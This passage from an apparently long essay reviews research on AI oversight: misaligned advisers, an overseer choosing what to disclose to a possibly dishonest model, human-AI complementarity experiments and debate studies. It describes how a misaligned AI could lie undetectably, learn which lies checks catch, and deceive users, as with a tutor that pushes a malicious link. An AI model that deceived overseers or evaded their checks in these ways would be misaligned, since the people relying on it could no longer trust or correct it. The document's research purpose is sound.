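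In a third version, the user tests all the advisers in advance and then consults only the best one. The user is then guaranteed to lose at most $2\varepsilon$, however the two sides' information is related. But this loss is measured against an aligned adviser who has to communicate in the same way. If the advisers could only state probabilities, even an aligned one would leave the owner at 50 per cent.

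To test whether a suitable average is likely to exist, Collina and colleagues gave a language model 100 variations of a prompt for rating films and measured the squared error against average human ratings. The best weighted combination had about 75 per cent less error than the best single version, but the simple average had more. For ethical judgments, where another prompt supplied the target ratings, the best combination reduced the error by about 52 per cent.

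These experiments support the idea that a mixture can be better aligned than any of its parts, but varying a prompt produces only mild misalignment. If every adviser's maker earned money from police visits, no average of the advisers would remove the bias. The theorems also assume the advisers all have the same information and don't collude. If only one adviser tracked the thief and it stayed silent, the others couldn't supply the missing information.

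### What the overseer should disclose

If the overseer discloses everything it knows, an honest model can combine that with its own information to work out the answer. But the disclosure also shows a dishonest model which lies would be useful and which ones the overseer could detect.

In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) analyse a similar choice for a designer who doesn't know whether a medical AI is aligned. The designer knows that 40 per cent of patients need a risky treatment. Treating a patient who needs it is worth 1, treating one who doesn't is worth −1, and doing nothing is worth 0. Without further information, the designer treats nobody.

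Now the designer shows the AI an attribute that 40 per cent of patients have, and asks how it relates to the need for treatment. In the best case, the patients who have it are exactly those who need treatment, the AI says so, and the average payoff is 0.4. In the worst case, the same is true of the attribute, but the AI reports that none of the patients with it need treatment and that two-thirds of the others do. This fits the known total of 40 per cent, so the designer can't detect the lie. The designer treats the 60 per cent without the attribute, none of whom need it, and the average payoff is −0.6. If these were the only two cases, disclosure would be worthwhile only if the best case had a probability above 60 per cent.

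The designer can disclose some attributes and withhold others. If only a quarter of patients need treatment, an attribute that singles out 1 per cent lets a misaligned AI cause the mistreatment of at most that 1 per cent. Fudenberg and Liang conclude that the designer should reveal attributes that identify rare groups with a high need for treatment, and group the remaining patients together. A cautious overseer could likewise disclose facts that affect only a few decisions, and disclose more as its trust in the model grows.

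An overseer with complementary information can also separate the facts the model needs from those that only help check its answers. The model may need to know where the diamond was, but not about the hidden scale under each case. Suppose the owner checks the scale on one night in ten. If the model knows which nights, it can lie safely on the other nine. Otherwise, lying is worthwhile only if the gain from an undetected lie is more than a ninth of the penalty for getting caught.

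Such a check may not stay secret if it affects the model's training, because the model can learn from its rewards which lies fail. The owner should keep some checks out of training and use them only for testing.

Some facts can help a model either report a theft or hide it. If the museum's owner tells the model that the cleaner has left, an honest model can point out that someone used the cleaner's badge, but a model trying to hide the theft would learn which door event to leave out of its report. The owner can reduce this risk by first getting the model's full record of the night and storing a copy that the model can't alter, and only then disclosing who has left. The model has to choose what to put in the record before it learns which omission would help it.

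## Experiments with human overseers

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Samuel Bowman and colleagues tested whether people using an unreliable language model could do better than people alone or the model alone. Participants answered difficult multiple-choice questions while chatting with the model. Some questions tested factual knowledge and others tested understanding of a long text. People using the model did better than both on each kind of question. Participants said they had cross-examined the model and asked it for specific facts, which Bowman and colleagues thought had helped.

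Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalyzed the conversations and suggest a simpler explanation. People may have answered the factual questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. Participants who got a factual question right sent the model 4.5 messages on average, and those who got it wrong sent 5.6. In a replication, the figures were 3.6 and 5.8. This evidence is indirect, since harder questions might also lead to longer conversations. The reading questions also showed no such pattern.

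Suppose someone knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions, and the model is right 70 per cent of the time whether or not the person knows the answer. If the person answers those 40 and defers to the model on the rest, they get 82 correct answers, 12 more than the model would alone. If the model improves to 95 per cent, the same strategy gives 97, only 2 more than the model alone. The strategy also never combines what the person and the model know about a single question, so it wouldn't help the owner of the two display cases.

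### When people have no special knowledge

Recchia and colleagues then ran two studies on law, medicine and Lojban (an invented language), topics that few participants would know much about. In the first, 192 people each answered four two-option questions before and after talking to an OpenAI model from 2023. (The paper calls it GPT-4 in one place and GPT-3.5 in another.) The model's answer was right on three of the four. Participants knew it was right most of the time but not always. Half of them also read arguments the model had written for both answers.

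Participants were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 71 per cent with the model. They would have scored 75 per cent by always accepting its answer. Reading both arguments did not significantly change overall accuracy, but it improved accuracy on the questions the model got wrong. People who read both arguments moved less towards the model's answer.

In 72 conversations, the participant reached the right answer even though the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model gave the right answer during the conversation. In 40, the participant got the model to contradict itself, worked out the answer from its replies, or both. Only one participant reported already knowing the answer. People can therefore sometimes correct a model without knowing more than it does, although Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a competent liar.

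The second study gave people more time and better sources. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers read an answer written by GPT-4 and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. GPT-4's answers were again right 75 per cent of the time. Half of the freelancers also received GPT-4's suggestions for what to look up. The freelancers were right 73 per cent of the time with the suggestions and 74 per cent without. Another ten people, who did the research with no AI help, scored 73 per cent, and the best two beat all 106 of the others.

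After doing their own research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Another possible cause is double counting, which means treating overlapping evidence as independent. For example, someone who mistakes a copy of an 80 per cent reliable report for a second, independent one will be 94 per cent sure instead of 80. Amin and colleagues model a person who double counts and find that advice from a weak AI can then make decisions worse. Participants may have made this mistake, since GPT-4 had probably learned from some of the same web pages they consulted.

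### How often people are right when the model is wrong

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) collected 1,886 items that test knowledge, fact-checking, reasoning, reading long texts and spotting deception. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered each item 20 times, and the researchers used its most common answer. They collected at least three human answers per item from a pool of 420 people. They then dropped one set of questions that the model nearly always got right.

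On the 952 remaining test items, the model was right 68.9 per cent of the time and the majority answer among participants was right 49.9 per cent of the time. The best rule for choosing between them scored 69.3 per cent, a gain of about four items over the model alone, and the study was far too small to rule out luck. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9 per cent of items, so even a perfect rule would have reached only about 78 per cent. Participants could also use the internet and other AI tools, which may have made their mistakes more like the model's.

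*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) was a larger study and found more room for improvement. It used 3,957 items from tasks chosen partly because models do poorly on them. Groups of three people were right 62.5 per cent of the time and the model Claude Sonnet 65.3 per cent. The people were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7 per cent of items, so a rule that chose the right answer whenever either source had it would score 78.0 per cent. Sonnet's errors overlapped less with people's errors than with those of Gemini, a Google model. But the researchers tried 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and sources of answers, and the best rule for each did slightly worse on average than the better source alone.

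These percentages overstate how much people know, because they include lucky guesses. If every question had two options, people guessing at random would correctly answer half of the questions Sonnet got wrong, or about 17 per cent of all items.

The percentages also exclude answers that the two sides could reach only by combining their facts. In the two-case example, if the owner and the model each guessed independently, at least one would be right on three nights out of four. A perfect rule for choosing between their guesses would score 75 per cent, although combining their facts would give the right answer every night.

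### Why the model's confidence didn't identify those items

The simplest rule uses the people's answer when the model's confidence is below some threshold, and the model's answer otherwise. This works only if people do better than the model on the items where its confidence is low.

In Xu and colleagues' study, GPT-5-mini's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones fairly well on a mixed set of items, with an AUROC of about 0.81. But people did no better than the model on 122 test items chosen for low confidence. The majority answer among people was right 35.2 per cent of the time, and the model's answer 37.7 per cent. Many of these questions were hard for both people and the model.

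People had more to add when the task was to spot deception. In one set of conversations, an AI tutor secretly tried to get a user to do something unsafe. People noticed attempts to obtain someone's email address that the model missed, and the model noticed suspicious links that people missed. But on the deception tasks, the model's confidence had an AUROC of about 0.50, no better than chance.

Calibration, which adjusts stated confidence to match actual accuracy, can't fix this. A model that is 77 per cent confident on every item and right 77 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help decide which items to send to a person.

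Private facts would create a further problem, which these experiments did not test because people and models worked from the same material. The museum's model would be equally confident in its answer whether or not the cleaner had left, so a rule based only on its confidence would give the same result in both situations, even though the owner can tell them apart.

Confidence was more useful in an experiment at Google DeepMind. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people and an AI fact-checker judged 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. The fact-checker was right 87.7 per cent of the time, and the people's majority verdict was right 80.6 per cent of the time. On the 280 sentences where the fact-checker's confidence was 62 per cent or lower, people were right 71.3 per cent of the time and the fact-checker 60.5 per cent. Using people's verdicts on those sentences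 raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent. The researchers chose the threshold using the same sentences, which probably inflates the result a little.

### How assistance affects people's judgment

An overseer can look at the model's work before deciding, instead of choosing between separate answers. All three groups of researchers tested this. The table shows how much each kind of help changed people's accuracy, in percentage points.

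| Help people received | When the model was right | When the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results and quotations from DeepMind's fact-checker | +8.0 | +2.5 |
| Two suggested answers from GPT-5-mini | +17.4 | +5.3 |
| Subtasks from GPT-5-mini | −7.7 | +1.2 |
| Up to three suggested answers from Claude Sonnet | +7.3 | −16.1 |
| Subtasks from Gemini | +11.5 | −14.4 |

The first three rows cover only items on which the model had low confidence, and none of the changes in their last column is statistically significant. The last two rows also include items on which the model was confidently wrong, which may be why the losses are so large. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparisons don't establish that the assistance caused these changes. The changes are still worrying, because an overseer is most useful when the model is wrong.

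The DeepMind experiments suggest that people's accuracy depends on which parts of the fact-checker's output they see. When Jain and colleagues showed people only search results and quotations, they did better on sentences the fact-checker had judged correctly and no worse on those it had misjudged. Using these people's verdicts on the low-confidence sentences raised overall accuracy to 91.3 per cent. When people also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict, they did significantly worse on the sentences it had misjudged. But once the participants had more practice, the quotations no longer helped, and showing them the verdict and confidence along with everything else made them less accurate.

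Dividing a question into subtasks can leave out the original question entirely. In one of Xu and colleagues' conversations, a tutor giving gardening advice tried to get the user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini divided the item into ten subtasks on topics such as weeds and keeping cats away. None was about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so a person who would have recognised the trick had little chance to say so. With this method, the final answer was wrong on every deception item in the low-confidence test set.

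### Complementarity as a goal of oversight

Jain and colleagues argue that people should stay involved in oversight even if AI systems become better at judging most things. People may still know things that AI systems don't, or may resist tricks that fool an AI judge. Human values also change, and an AI system may need to ask people what they want in a completely new situation. An AI judge might also sabotage the process, and society has much more experience of deciding when to trust people than when to trust AI systems.

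The first reason depends on people keeping some advantage, and the evidence for that is mixed. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. They tended to do better together when people alone were more accurate than the AI, which will become less common as models improve.

Critics have also challenged the argument about values. People's judgments are inconsistent and depend on how a question is framed, so making them more "accurate" may not be a well-defined aim. If an AI could predict a committee's decision, it could use the prediction without convening the committee. Defenders reply that somebody would have to check the predictions, and that values might change afterwards.

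An AI that predicts the committee's verdict is a human simulator. This may be acceptable for questions about what people want, if their considered verdict determines the right answer, but not for questions of fact.

The argument from trust doesn't require people to know more than the AI. Even an overseer who knew less could be a useful check if their mistakes were different from the AI's and the AI couldn't control them. But this benefit would disappear if the overseer learned to accept whatever the AI said.

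### Debates about a text the judge can't read

Some experiments give the overseer and the model different information. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), for example, both debaters read a text that the judge can't see. Earlier research, summarized in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), found that judges do better with a debate than with a single adviser when a text is hidden from them, but that debate doesn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly when there is no hidden text.

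The single adviser is a fairly weak baseline, because these experiments usually make it argue for the wrong answer half the time. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the human judges' errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. Always trusting such an adviser gives 50 per cent accuracy, whereas always trusting the model in Recchia and colleagues' studies gave 75 per cent. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published oversight method that had helped human judges more than a modern model arguing for the answer it favoured. The DeepMind quotations are a partial counterexample, since they helped people more than the fact-checker's verdict and confidence did.

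When debaters can read a text that is hidden from the judge, only the judge lacks information, as discussions of ELK usually assume. A capable debater can work out the answer that everyone's combined information supports, and the judge only has to tell which side is defending it. When the judge also has information the debaters lack, the debaters may not know that answer, so an honest debater might argue for the wrong side.

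In their own experiments, Carro and colleagues gave the debaters no private text. They recruited 507 people to judge claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, and arranged for about half of them to start with a mistaken belief about the general topic. After a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, individual judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, which is still not much better than chance. With a single adviser, accuracy did not change significantly, going from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

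The judge had private information of a sort, since these debaters didn't know what the judge believed. But a mistaken belief makes the answer harder to find, whereas the owner's knowledge of where the diamond was is half of the answer.

### Giving people private facts

The radiology experiment mentioned earlier comes closer to testing complementary information, because doctors judged some X-rays with both AI assistance and the patient's history. A debate experiment could do something similar by splitting a detective story in two. The debaters would read one half, and the judge would read the other and then name the culprit. Researchers would also need to test how well people do with each half alone and with the whole story, to find out whether the halves are informational complements and how close the debate brings the judge to the answers people give after reading the whole story. Researchers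 don't seem to have published such an experiment.

The existing studies also provide little evidence about models that hide what they know, because none gave people an assistant trained to conceal a fact. The misleading advisers and debaters followed instructions to defend an assigned answer. Xu et al. and Shi et al. asked people to judge records of deceptive AI behaviour, but recognising deception in a record is different from getting a hidden fact out of a model.

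Researchers could test this with secret-keeping models like those built by Cywiński and colleagues. They could train a model to hide which case the thief robbed, tell only the participant where the diamond was, and let the participant question the model. If the participant gave the wrong answer, the researchers, who would know both facts, could check the transcript to see whether the participant had failed to learn the model's fact or had learned it but failed to combine it with the diamond's location.
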